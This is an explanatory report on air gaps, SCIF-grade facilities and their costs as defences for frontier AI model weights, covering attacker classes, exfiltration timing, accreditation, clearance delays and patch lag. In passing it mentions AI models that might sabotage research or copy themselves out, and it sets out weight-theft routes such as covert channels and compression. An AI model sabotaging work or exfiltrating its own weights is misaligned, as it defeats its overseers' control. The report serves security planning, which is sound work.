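# Air-gapped networks and SCIF-grade facilities: what they cost, how they have been breached, and when frontier AI needs them

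## What is an isolated network, and what is it meant to stop?

An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a computer system and less trusted networks such as the public internet. The name comes from plumbing, where a gap between tap and basin keeps dirty water from flowing back into the clean supply. Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep classified networks behind air gaps, and so do some stock exchanges, lotteries and nuclear power plants. A Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF, is a room or building accredited by the US government for its most restricted intelligence. The two are often used together because an agency that isolates a network usually also wants to control who can physically reach it, which an air gap alone doesn't do.

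In the last few years, the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models have become possible customers for both air-gapped networks and SCIF-grade facilities. A trained model is a set of computer files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. Isolation would make the files harder to copy, but few commercial firms have ever accepted the expense and slower work it would bring.

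### Three things people call an air gap

The simplest case is a single computer whose owner has removed or disabled its network hardware. Data can reach it only through the keyboard or on something a person carries over, such as a USB stick. Such a machine is easy to understand and inspect, but of little use to a team.

An offline local network connects machines, perhaps thousands of them, to each other within one site and to nothing outside it. The control system of a power plant might work this way. Staff have to bring in every software update by hand, so the machines tend to run old software with known security flaws, and an intruder who reaches one machine may spread to the rest quickly. Another problem is that engineers add a part-time link for monitoring or updates, and people keep calling the network air-gapped when it no longer is.

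The loosest use of the term covers classified wide-area networks such as SIPRNet, which carries the US military's traffic up to the Secret level. Such a network joins many sites, some of them on different continents. Devices at each site encrypt all traffic before it leaves the building, because it may then cross lines that outsiders could tap. These networks are called air-gapped because ordinary internet traffic has no route in, but their sites are physically connected, and only encryption protects the traffic between them.

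Proposals for AI companies follow this last pattern. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), draft rules from a non-profit task force, describes an "air-gapped" network that may span several data centres and offices joined by encrypted links. It calls for two encryption devices in series on each link, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. It lists as an open question whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a nation-state.

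What a reported "air gap" breach shows depends on the kind of network that was breached. A worm that spreads through a military network with many users and sites is weak evidence about what would happen to a single offline machine in a locked room.

### What a SCIF adds

An air gap cuts off cable and radio connections, but it does not stop a microphone in the ceiling or a visitor who pockets a disk. A SCIF is meant to guard against threats like these. The US intelligence directive ICD 705 and its technical specifications set the rules for building and accrediting one. As Thiergart and colleagues summarize them, the rules require the walls, floor and ceiling to form a closed shell, thick enough that people outside cannot make out speech. The rules also require alarms on the entrances and in the space within, as well as shielding and filtered power to contain the faint signals that all electronic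 equipment gives off. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study of these signals and the measures against them. Only vetted people may enter without an escort. The last step is accreditation, in which a government official formally decides that the facility may hold classified material.

An air gap and a SCIF can each exist without the other. A SCIF may be a conference room with no computer, built to protect secret conversations. An offline computer that draws lottery numbers can sit in an ordinary locked office, where a hacker abroad can't reach it but a burglar can. If a SCIF contained an internet-connected computer, hackers could attack it remotely despite the room's protection against intruders.

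A private company can also build to SCIF rules without holding any classified material. Thiergart and colleagues propose this for AI labs, with the company's chief security officer or site security manager replacing the accrediting official and the company's own vetting replacing government clearances, though they doubt that private vetting is enough. The result is not strictly a SCIF, because no government has accredited it. "SCIF-grade" is a fair description, except that a private firm cannot investigate its staff as a government can.

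### What an attacker has to do

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the source of much of the vocabulary in this field, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, considered how attackers "reach, gain access to, and exfiltrate" a trained model. For isolated networks in general it helps to divide the work slightly differently, into three steps:

1. Get in. The attacker needs a foothold on a machine inside, whether through malicious software, a tampered device or a person.
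2. Act or communicate. The foothold must do something useful, either by following instructions that it brought along or by receiving new ones from its operator.
3. Get data out. Moving data out of a protected system without permission is known as exfiltration.

Against an ordinary company, an attacker can carry out all three steps over the same internet connection. From another country, they can break in, look around, send commands, correct mistakes and download the results. An air gap removes that connection, so each step needs its own solution. Something or someone has to carry the malicious software across. Once the software is inside, its operator usually cannot see what it has found or tell it what to try next. The attacker also needs a way to get stolen data out, which might be another removable drive, an insider who carries it out, or a covert channel, a path never intended to carry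 data, such as sound or radio noise from a computer.

Sabotage needs only the first two of the three steps that theft requires. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, did not have to send any data out to do its harm. Likewise, an attacker can plant a hidden behaviour in an AI model, to be triggered later, without taking anything out of the building. An attacker who wants to know whether the sabotage worked does need some source of information, but that can be a spy or a satellite picture. Measures that only restrict what goes out therefore protect against theft but not sabotage, which a defender has to stop at the first or second step. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 policy proposal by Nevo, calls for protecting AI systems from theft, malicious modification and sabotage, which requires much more than preventing leaks.

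Insiders have an advantage because their work already gives them access to the facility. Some AI researchers also count the model itself as a possible insider. Thiergart and colleagues mention models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out, and they expect defences against such models to overlap considerably with those against foreign states.

RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model from an AI company, sorted into nine groups. Getting digital access to an air-gapped network is only one of them. Others include bribery, extortion, getting a spy hired, tampering with equipment the company buys, eavesdropping, armed break-in and military takeover. RAND judges that heavy spending against one group does not make up for a gap in another. An air gap protects strongly against intrusion over the network, but only partially at best against most of the other attacks.

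### Model weights

The main asset in the AI debate is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training sets these numbers by passing enormous amounts of data through the model on thousands of specialised chips. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

Model weights are attractive to steal because they cost far more to make than to use. In 2024 RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief also needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its basic structure, but the structure is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the weights may partly reveal it. The thief can also run the copy without the maker's restrictions or monitoring.

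Stolen model weights can be used immediately, unlike other AI secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares weights with the techniques and know-how behind a model. A stolen technique is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though it may then improve one model after another. Techniques can also leak through conversation or when someone changes jobs, whereas weights are too large for anyone to memorise.

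Most leading labs do not publish the sizes of their models, but a few figures are public. Mistral Large 4, a French model, has 1 trillion weights, or parameters, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Anyone can download those weights, so they do not need protection from theft, and the model serves here only as an example of size. The analyst Alan D. Thompson quotes the chief executive of xAI as saying in November 2025 that Grok-3 and Grok-4 are based on a model with 3 trillion parameters and that Grok-5 has 6 trillion. Each parameter takes up between half a byte and two bytes of storage, depending on the precision that the developer keeps. The Mistral model would therefore take up 0.5 to 2 terabytes, and Grok-5 would take up 3 to 12. A few terabytes is a reasonable estimate for a frontier model in 2026, though the sizes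 of the largest unreleased models are quite uncertain.

A few terabytes of data is hard to send over a network unnoticed but easy to carry, since it fits on a handful of portable drives or one large one.

AI companies face a problem that intelligence agencies mostly do not. Customers use AI companies' models over the internet, so a model on sale has to run on machines that answer outside requests. A company can completely air-gap a model it keeps for its own use, but can only partly isolate one it sells to the public.

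### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much isolation is enough depends on who is trying to get in. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions, which come down to this:

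| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Examples | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
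| OC4 | 100, with varied skills | A year | $10 million | Routine operations of leading state agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The 2026 standard keeps RAND's definition of the top class. Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, backed by state infrastructure and access built up over decades. The budget covers only the single operation, so a state that already has a stock of undisclosed software flaws, or an agent at a supplier, does not pay for them again.

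The top two classes, OC4 and OC5, differ in frequency as much as in size. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. An AI company might reasonably expect to be a routine target of OC4 operations, but it would face an OC5 operation only if it were among the most important targets in the world.

The levels describe expected results, and RAND is less confident about the higher ones. An SL1 system can "likely" thwart amateurs, but the standard for SL5 is only that somebody could plausibly claim the system thwarts most OC5 operations. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

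Isolation begins at SL4, where the weights are kept in separate storage and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. At SL5 the weights, except for copies in production use, sit on a completely isolated network, under protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most restricted intelligence. RAND went this far because off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not then defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND also wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable. A year later Nevo, who had worked on the RAND report, found no existing facility that could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the top class of attacker.

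### How long a theft takes

For anything as large as a set of weights, the third step of an attack takes time, and simple division gives a first estimate of how much:

time to steal = size of the data ÷ rate at which they can leave

A thief could copy a 6-terabyte model in 80 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the defender imposes an egress limit of 100 gigabytes of outgoing data a day, the same theft takes at least 60 days. Through a covert channel of 1,000 bits per second, it would take about 1,500 years. But that channel could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second, so a leak too slow to matter much for the model's weights can still expose the key that protects them.

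The longer a theft takes, the more chances the defender has to notice it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed probability *p* of detection per day, so a theft lasting *T* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1 percent, a ten-day theft succeeds about 90 percent of the time and a hundred-day theft about 37 percent. Companies already act on this reasoning. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for example, listed controls on outgoing bandwidth among its protections for weights in May 2025.

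The 60-day estimate above divides the size of the weights by the egress limit, and both numbers need care. The relevant size is the smallest at which a stolen copy is still worth having, and Brown and colleagues found that a thief can compress weights much further than developers do for normal use. They reached sixteenfold compression with little loss of quality, which would cut the 60 days to less than four. Their main tests used small models, so a frontier model could compress less or more, though there is some indication in their results that large models compress better. The egress limit applies only to the channel on which the defender has installed it. Someone could still copy all 6 terabytes to a drive and walk out, and the defence against that is a search at the exit.

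## What does a SCIF-grade facility cost to build and accredit?

Searching people at the exit works only if the building has no other way out. ICD 705 and its technical specifications describe such buildings. Defence contractors regularly build to these rules, so market prices are available. In 2025 and 2026 they ranged from about $350 to over $1,000 per square foot. Accreditation usually takes another 6 to 18 months.

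The directive, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), is only a few pages long. The construction detail is in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), a manual of about a hundred pages plus forms.

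### What the rules require

Published prices are for finished rooms, so estimating how much any one feature adds to the cost is partly guesswork. The sources of the extra work are easier to identify.

In an ordinary office, the partitions often stop at the suspended ceiling, so anyone can push up a tile and climb over. According to a presentation from the Society of American Military Engineers, SCIF walls are made either of steel or timber studs that run from the true floor to the true ceiling, with plywood or metal mesh to resist a break-in, or of concrete or masonry. These are ordinary materials, and most of the expense is probably labour, because the barrier has to continue behind every beam and around every pipe.

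The same walls also have to block speech. The usual requirement is a sound transmission class of 45 or 50, compared with the 30s for an ordinary office partition. Builders reach that rating with several layers of wallboard, insulation in the cavities and sealant at the joints. The room also needs an acoustic door and a lock that the government has tested and approved. Accrediting officials may accept substitutes for many construction details if the result is at least as secure, but they can't accept a substitute for the lock.

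Ducts, pipes and cables have to cross the perimeter. Steel bars keep a person from crawling through a duct, and bends and baffles keep voices from travelling along it. Each opening adds a small job, so a room with complicated ventilation costs more than its floor area would suggest.

Alarms and access controls add equipment to the construction cost and guards to the running costs. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center mentions response times of 15 minutes and, for a stricter accreditation, 5 minutes. A site far from any police station or guard post would have to keep its own response force.

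Radio shielding is the most expensive item on the list, and some SCIFs do without it. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* explains that a government specialist, called a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority, decides whether a room needs shielding based on the risk at the site. If it does, builders add foil to the walls, install special doors, filter the power supply and put non-conducting breaks in metal pipes (a later section explains how shielding works).

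According to the accounting and advisory firm Plante Moran, everyone who works on the construction must be a US citizen, some need security clearances, and security staff oversee the site throughout. With these requirements, fewer contractors can bid, which raises the price of everything else.

### What builders and advisers quote

A SCIF costs $350 to $1,000 per square foot to build, according to *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (early 2025), an article in the trade magazine Area Development. In May 2026, Plante Moran put the figure at around $500 for larger facilities and often over $1,000 for small or complex ones. A facilities security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, writing in the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026), put the cost at several times that of ordinary office space.

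These figures are rules of thumb from people in the business, and none comes with contracts that would let an outsider check it. Advisers also have some interest in persuading clients that SCIFs are expensive and need early planning. The rise from $350 to $500 at the lower end isn't reliable evidence of inflation, because the two sources may describe different kinds of room.

Small rooms cost more per square foot partly because they have more wall relative to their floor area. A square room of 1,000 square feet has about 126 feet of wall, while one of 10,000 square feet has 400 feet, or 40 feet per 1,000 square feet of floor. Other costs hardly depend on size. A small conference room needs an approved lock, an alarm system, a security plan and a set of inspections, much as a whole floor does.

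Official figures would be a better test. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gave each intelligence agency 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to estimate the cost to the government of bringing its SCIFs into line with ICD 705. The estimates go to congressional committees, and the act does not require anyone to publish them. The most recent public official method for estimating SCIF costs dates from 2012.

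### The Army's formula

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) was a tool for early budgets, and it expired in 2014. It starts from a baseline, the cost per square foot of a general-purpose office of the same size in the same place. The planner then answers five questions about the project. Each answer carries one factor for construction and another for security labour, meaning the people who plan and supervise security during the work. The planner adds up the factors and multiplies:

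extra cost per square foot = baseline × (sum of construction factors + sum of security factors)

The Corps worked through the case of a 7,500-square-foot SCIF inside a US brigade headquarters:

| Question | Answer in the example | Construction | Security labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5,000 to 50,000 square feet | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Threat | Low or medium | 0 | 0.50 |
| TEMPEST | Sound protection only, no radio shielding | 0.30 | 0.10 |
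| Location | United States | 0 | 0 |
| Labour supply | United States | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.80 | 0.90 |

In this example, SCIF construction adds $202 per square foot to a baseline of $252.40, and security labour adds another $227. For the whole SCIF, that is $1.5 million for the stronger construction and $1.7 million for watching the builders. The headquarters would cost $7 million without its SCIF features, and making 17 percent of its floor area a SCIF raises that by 46 percent.

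These sums exclude the ordinary building, which the Corps priced at $161 per square foot, so the finished SCIF costs about $590 per square foot in 2012 dollars. US consumer prices have risen by more than 40 percent since then, which would bring the figure to over $800. That falls well between Plante Moran's prices for large and small rooms, so the firm's figures look about right. This check is rough because construction prices do not follow consumer prices exactly and a private quote may leave out some of the security labour.

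The formula also gives a rough price for shielding. Changing the TEMPEST answer to "shielding required" raises the construction factor from 0.30 to 1.00 and the security factor from 0.10 to 0.20. This adds $202 per square foot, as much as all the other construction extras in the example combined.

Building abroad costs even more. When the Corps repeated the example for a friendly foreign country, the extra cost rose from $3.2 million to $5.9 million. Most of the increase was security labour. The US government has reason to pay for this labour because it found bugs in the structure of an embassy that foreign workers had built.

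### Who accredits a facility, and how long it takes

Under ICD 705, the head of an intelligence agency may accredit a SCIF or delegate the decision to an accrediting official. The agency that holds the contract approves a contractor's facility, according to *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities*, a paper by two long-serving security specialists, Spangler and Adler. An AI company with no classified contract would therefore normally have no agency to ask for accreditation.

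This is a problem for smaller firms because some government tenders require a ready-to-use SCIF. Plante Moran points out that a firm without one cannot win the work that would pay for it. Some firms rent accredited space instead, but Area Development notes that there are few providers and that some agencies do not allow it.

The accreditation process should start before anyone draws up construction plans. The company's site security manager sends the accrediting official floor plans and checklists covering the building and its TEMPEST risks. The official passes the TEMPEST documents to the government specialist, who decides whether the room needs shielding. Companies that order materials or sign contracts before that decision risk having to redo the work. Buying a prefabricated SCIF does not remove this risk, since the National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers'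 claims that their products are ready to accredit may be inaccurate.

After construction, the facility goes through inspections and tests of its sound and TEMPEST protection, then receives an interim or final accreditation. The company may install classified computer networks only after that, and these need their own approval, sometimes from a different official. That last stage can be fairly quick. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which supervises many contractors' classified systems, reported an average of 64 days in March 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026).

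Estimates for accrediting the building are longer and vary somewhat. Plante Moran gives 6 to 18 months, not counting planning and construction. At the March 2026 meeting, an industry representative complained of 12 to 18 months. *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, gives 12 to 24 months "or longer" for planning, construction and accreditation together, which is possible only if accreditation goes well or overlaps with the building work. Area Development warned in early 2025 that accreditation times might double to 24 to 36 months, but they had not done so by March 2026.

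One bottleneck is staff. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Transcript of the 74th Meeting* (2025) records contractors asking in May 2025 to carry out their own TEMPEST tests because the government had too few certified specialists. Another is mistrust between agencies. Under ICD 705, any SCIF accredited without a waiver should be available to all agencies, but Spangler and Adler describe agencies that treat contractors' facilities as their own property and make other agencies ask permission to use them. They also think that officials tick off requirements instead of weighing the risks at each site, as the rules tell them to, and that the resulting upgrades could cost taxpayers hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, though they do not show how they reached that figure.

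### What changed in 2025

Many accounts from 2025 describe a new and much stricter ICD 705. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), a briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight, called it the largest update in 15 years. According to the briefing, every SCIF now needed radio shielding built into its walls, ceilings and doors, which meant that many existing facilities, perhaps most, would have to be completely rebuilt. Contractors had to produce plans by the end of 2025 and carry them out over the next four to five years.

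The directive's text does not support this. In November 2025 the government's website still had the 2010 version, with a technical amendment about which office is responsible. It contains no general shielding requirement and no refitting deadline. It lets agencies keep using facilities that predate it under the older standards until those facilities come up for re-accreditation.

Contractors did face new demands, but these came from other documents. According to the Security Industry Association, a memorandum from the Director of National Intelligence in January 2025 required all SCIFs to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. This would have ended the directive's allowance for older facilities that met earlier standards. The May 2025 transcript confirms that companies were writing compliance plans, many of them due that December, and that different agencies were giving them different dates. Individual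 services had also set their own shielding rules. The Navy has required shielding in all its new and renovated SCIFs since July 2023, according to Adamo Security, which builds them. The lawyers and trade writers seem to have described several of these demands as a single new directive.

On May 4, 2026, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the requirement for compliance plans. Cushman & Wakefield interprets this as ending the common 2028 timetable and leaving individual agencies and programmes to set the schedule. Version 1.5.1 of the technical specifications stayed in force, but a forthcoming revision may also apply to existing facilities. The Security Industry Association's article, published almost three months later, still gives the end of 2028 as the deadline and does not mention the withdrawal.

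The uncertainty also adds to the cost. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an industry body, complained that agencies had reviewed older facilities against updated requirements they had not explained clearly, at significant expense to companies whose rooms had already passed. At the March 2026 meeting, contractors said that a new government tool for assessing TEMPEST risk tended to rate every case as high. If the tool goes into use in that form, many more rooms will need shielding. Stolley and colleagues warn that refitting a finished room can cost more than rebuilding it, so a company planning a SCIF-grade building now would be wise to budget for shielding from the start.

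### A data hall of a million square feet

No frontier AI company has published the cost of a SCIF-grade data centre, but the prices for SCIF offices allow a rough estimate. At $500 to $1,000 per square foot, a million square feet would cost $500 million to $1 billion. This somewhat overstates the extra cost of building to SCIF grade, because the prices include the ordinary building the company would need anyway.

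The Army's formula gives a similar answer. For a US facility of more than 50,000 square feet under low or medium threat, the factors add up to 1.5 without shielding and 2.3 with it. With the same $252.40 baseline and 40 percent inflation, the extra cost is about $530 million without shielding and $810 million with it.

A gigawatt AI data centre costs tens of billions of dollars, including its chips. At an illustrative total of $40 billion, a premium of $500 million to $1 billion would be 1.25 to 2.5 percent of the cost. A $1 billion premium would exceed 5 percent only if the total were below $20 billion.

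Office prices are only a rough guide to the cost of data halls. A square hall of a million square feet has just 4 feet of outer wall for every 1,000 square feet of floor, against 126 in the small conference room, so its walls would add less to the cost per square foot. Power and cooling would add more, because a gigawatt site needs far more electricity and coolant than any office, and every cable and pipe that brings them in is an opening to seal. If the hall needs shielding, it also needs power filters on a scale that office prices don't cover. A site with thousands of construction workers might also struggle to find enough who qualify. I would not be surprised if the true premium were half the estimate or three times the estimate.

 

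The estimate is more reliable for researchers' offices. A thousand people at 150 square feet each need 150,000 square feet, which costs $75 million to $150 million at the same prices.

Delay could cost more than the building premium. Suppose $30 billion of the $40 billion site is chips with a useful life of five years. Each month they stand idle would then waste $500 million, which equals the lower estimate for the premium. A year's wait for accreditation would waste $6 billion. A company could limit the loss by timing its chip purchases to the approval, or by certifying the building itself, as the draft SL5 standard proposes. It would still have to fit the inspections and tests into its construction schedule.

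## What does isolation cost in working speed and out-of-date software?

After a SCIF-grade building is finished, its restrictions continue to slow work every day. Staff give up their phones and the web, new hires wait for vetting, and software and data arrive late. Regular statistics exist only for the vetting delay. A new employee of a US contractor waits about eight months on average for a Top Secret clearance. There is plenty of testimony about lost productivity but apparently no public time study. Out-of-date software used to be a fairly tolerable side effect of isolation, but it is now more dangerous because AI can turn a published fix into a working attack within hours.

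### A working day without phones or the web

Most employees of the US intelligence agencies work in SCIFs, where phones and many other devices are forbidden, according to Federal News Network. To call a doctor or look something up on an ordinary website, they have to leave the room or find a computer on another network.

People who know SCIF work think the conditions harm it. In *New Paper Offers Recommendations to Reimagine SCIF Life* (2023), the Intelligence and National Security Alliance asked for bonuses for SCIF work, technology as good as in commercial offices, and internet zones for personal messages. The non-profit research organisation MITRE argued in *The Future of the IC Workplace* (2021) that moving suitable work out of SCIFs would save floor space and commuting time and make staff more productive. In *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*, Bonham and Brown, who design such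 buildings, wrote that the surroundings affect productivity, morale and retention, but they gave no figures. These are all informed opinions, and some come from people with a commercial interest.

Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher leaves the room three times a day to use a phone or the web, and each trip takes ten minutes, including the walk and the stop at the locker. That is half an hour, or about 6 percent of an eight-hour day. Timing only these trips would probably miss most of the loss, because a programmer in an ordinary office looks things up dozens of times a day, and one who has to leave the room each time will mostly work without the answer.

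A second computer on an unclassified network saves some of the trips, if the accrediting official allows it in the room. The computer is cheap compared with a researcher's salary. Running two sets of accounts, email and technical support costs more, as does the staff time spent finding out which network holds the current version of a file. MITRE listed less duplication across networks as a benefit of moving unclassified data out, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of what that duplication costs.

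### Eight months for a clearance

An initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor takes 243 days on average: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. At both levels, the decision takes longer than the investigation. These are the latest figures from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, as reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances.

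For an AI company, 243 days is a better guide than the lower government-wide average. In the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the average for high-risk positions, which include those that need Top Secret clearances, fell from 205 days in late 2025 to 148 in early 2026, against a target of 75. That average leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. It also covers a very large number of military recruits, which is why ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) warns contractors against using it to predict their own waits.

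Older figures on clearance waits are less reliable. In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked clearance data from seven agencies. It found that 86 percent of the timeliness statistics it analysed were wrong, a third of them by 20 percent or more. Much of the data the government gave Congress and the public for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. Officials say they have corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards.

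About 80 percent of people going through vetting can start work after a preliminary check, before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies had supplied data. For high-risk positions, the preliminary check takes about 24 days. However, a new hire without a clearance cannot enter a SCIF alone, and needs either an escort or other work to do.

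If a lab hires 200 people a year and each waits 243 days, about 133 are waiting at any one time. With a 24-day wait, about 13 are. The lab could avoid most of the delay by hiring people who already hold clearances, since the War Department takes about two days to accept someone it has already vetted. But few leading AI researchers are likely to have a clearance, and those who aren't US citizens normally can't get one.

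A private lab without classified contracts would do its own vetting, which could be quicker. If that vetting proved too weak, the government might have to help, for example through classified contracts or new legal powers, according to *Open Questions*, part of the draft SL5 standard. The lab's staff could then join the government's vetting queue, and the contractor figures would apply to them too.

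### How a fix reaches an offline network

Patch lag is the time between the release of a software fix and its installation. A home laptop on the internet may install a fix overnight without its owner noticing. On an air-gapped network, people have to do each step:

1. The software's maker releases the fix. From this moment attackers can study it as well.
2. Staff download it on a separate, internet-connected machine and check the maker's digital signature, which shows that nobody has altered the file since the maker signed it.
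3. They scan the file for malicious software. A scan finds mostly what is already known, so it may miss an update that someone tampered with before the maker signed it.
4. They carry it in on a disk, or send it through an approved transfer device (the next section describes these).
5. They test it on a spare copy of the system. If the fix needs some other component that nobody brought in, they go back to step 2.
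6. They install it and usually restart the machines. On a training cluster this may have to wait for a break in a run that lasts weeks.

Staff usually collect fixes into batches, which adds a delay of its own:

greatest lag = time to process a batch + time between batches

If a batch of updates takes 14 days from download to installation, and staff download one every 30 days, the network is 14 days behind just after an update and 44 days behind just before the next. Downloading a batch every 15 days would cut the worst case to 29 days, but staff would have to scan and test twice as often.

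There seem to be no public measurements of patching delays on air-gapped or industrial networks, and the nearest figures are for organisations in general. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches put the median time to fully fix a flaw at 43 days. The survey covered flaws that attackers were known to be using, and organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of them in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. An offline network has most of the same delays, and staff must also carry the patches in, so it would have to be unusually well run to beat 43 days.

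Official deadlines are much shorter. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave civilian federal agencies new ones in *BOD 26-04* (2026). They depend on four facts: whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them total or only partial control. The security company Tenable summarised the result in *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026):

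| Deadline | Flaws it applies to |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a search for intruders | Attackers already use the flaw and it gives total control |
| 3 days | Some other dangerous cases, such as an automatable flaw that gives total control of a publicly reachable machine |
| 14 days | Most other flaws already in use, and several risky combinations |
| 60 days | Lower-risk cases, such as an automatable flaw that gives partial control of a machine outsiders can't reach |
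| Next scheduled upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

Agencies have until December 7, 2026 to comply. Lawyers at Wiley Rein called the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). The rules do not cover classified national security systems or private companies, so an air-gapped AI lab could measure itself against them but would not have to comply.

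### How quickly a fix becomes an attack

When a software fix is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then work out how to exploit machines that still run the old version. This used to take skilled people weeks. The WannaCry worm of 2017 appeared 59 days after Microsoft released the fix for the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

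The best recent evidence is *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), which tested how far AI models could turn published software fixes into working exploits on their own. The models were given 18 published fixes for the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. The fix behind the first exploit had become public 18 days before Mozilla released the version of Firefox that contained it. The test ran this part of Firefox on its own, so a real attacker would still have had to get past the browser's other defences.

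Windows was a harder test because Microsoft does not publish its source code. The models received the old and new program files and Microsoft's public notes for 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Mythos Preview crashed the test machine using 18 of the flaws, all within six hours. For eight of them, it also built a complete exploit that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. The other models built none, although one came close. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to lead to an attack, and Mythos Preview crashed the machine with 13 of those.

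Broader counts show the same trend. TechRadar's *Claude Mythos turns years of security research into 20-hour AI exploits* cites the Zero Day Clock project, which found that the time to exploit a flaw fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 20 hours in 2026. Montalbano's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Time Drops from 125 Days to 12 Hours* reports that Cogent Research analysed 69,159 published flaws and found a fall from 125 days in January 2025 to half a day in April 2026. The starting points are hard to reconcile, so the two counts probably measure different things. Both now put the time at less than a day, which no manual import procedure is likely to match.

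### Ninety days behind

The Windows test also allows a rough count of what a stale network leaves open. Its 21 flaws date from January and February 2026, and Microsoft normally publishes fixes once a month, so that is at least 10.5 a month. A network that is 90 days behind lacks about three monthly releases:

- known flaws left open: 10.5 × 3 ≈ 31
- flaws with a complete exploit, at the test's rate of 8 in 21: about 12
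- cost of building those exploits, at about $2,000 each: $24,000

Each of the 31 flaws could let someone with an ordinary account take over the machine. The count is a minimum, because it covers only one kind of flaw in one component of one product. It excludes browsers, network equipment, AI libraries and Linux, which most training clusters run. A network that catches up completely every 90 days would have fewer unpatched flaws on average, because the count would rise from zero to 31 and then drop back to zero with each update.

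If the lab cut its patching lag from 90 days to 30, about four of the 12 would remain, and an attacker needs only one exploit that works. Somewhat faster patching therefore reduces the risk by a smaller proportion than it reduces the count, at least against someone who already has a foothold inside.

### Does an unreachable machine need the fix?

The case for tolerating old software on an air-gapped network is that attackers can't use an exploit until they deliver it, and an air gap makes delivery much harder. Xiao and colleagues measured only the building of exploits, and they point out that an attacker must also find the target, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. CISA's deadlines partly reflect this, because taking a system off the internet can lengthen the time allowed for updates, as the law firm Covington explains in *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing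 Security Updates Based on Risk* on Inside Privacy.

Delaying updates has a small advantage. Software makers occasionally release an update that is faulty or has been tampered with, and operators who wait a few weeks may learn of the problem before installing the update.

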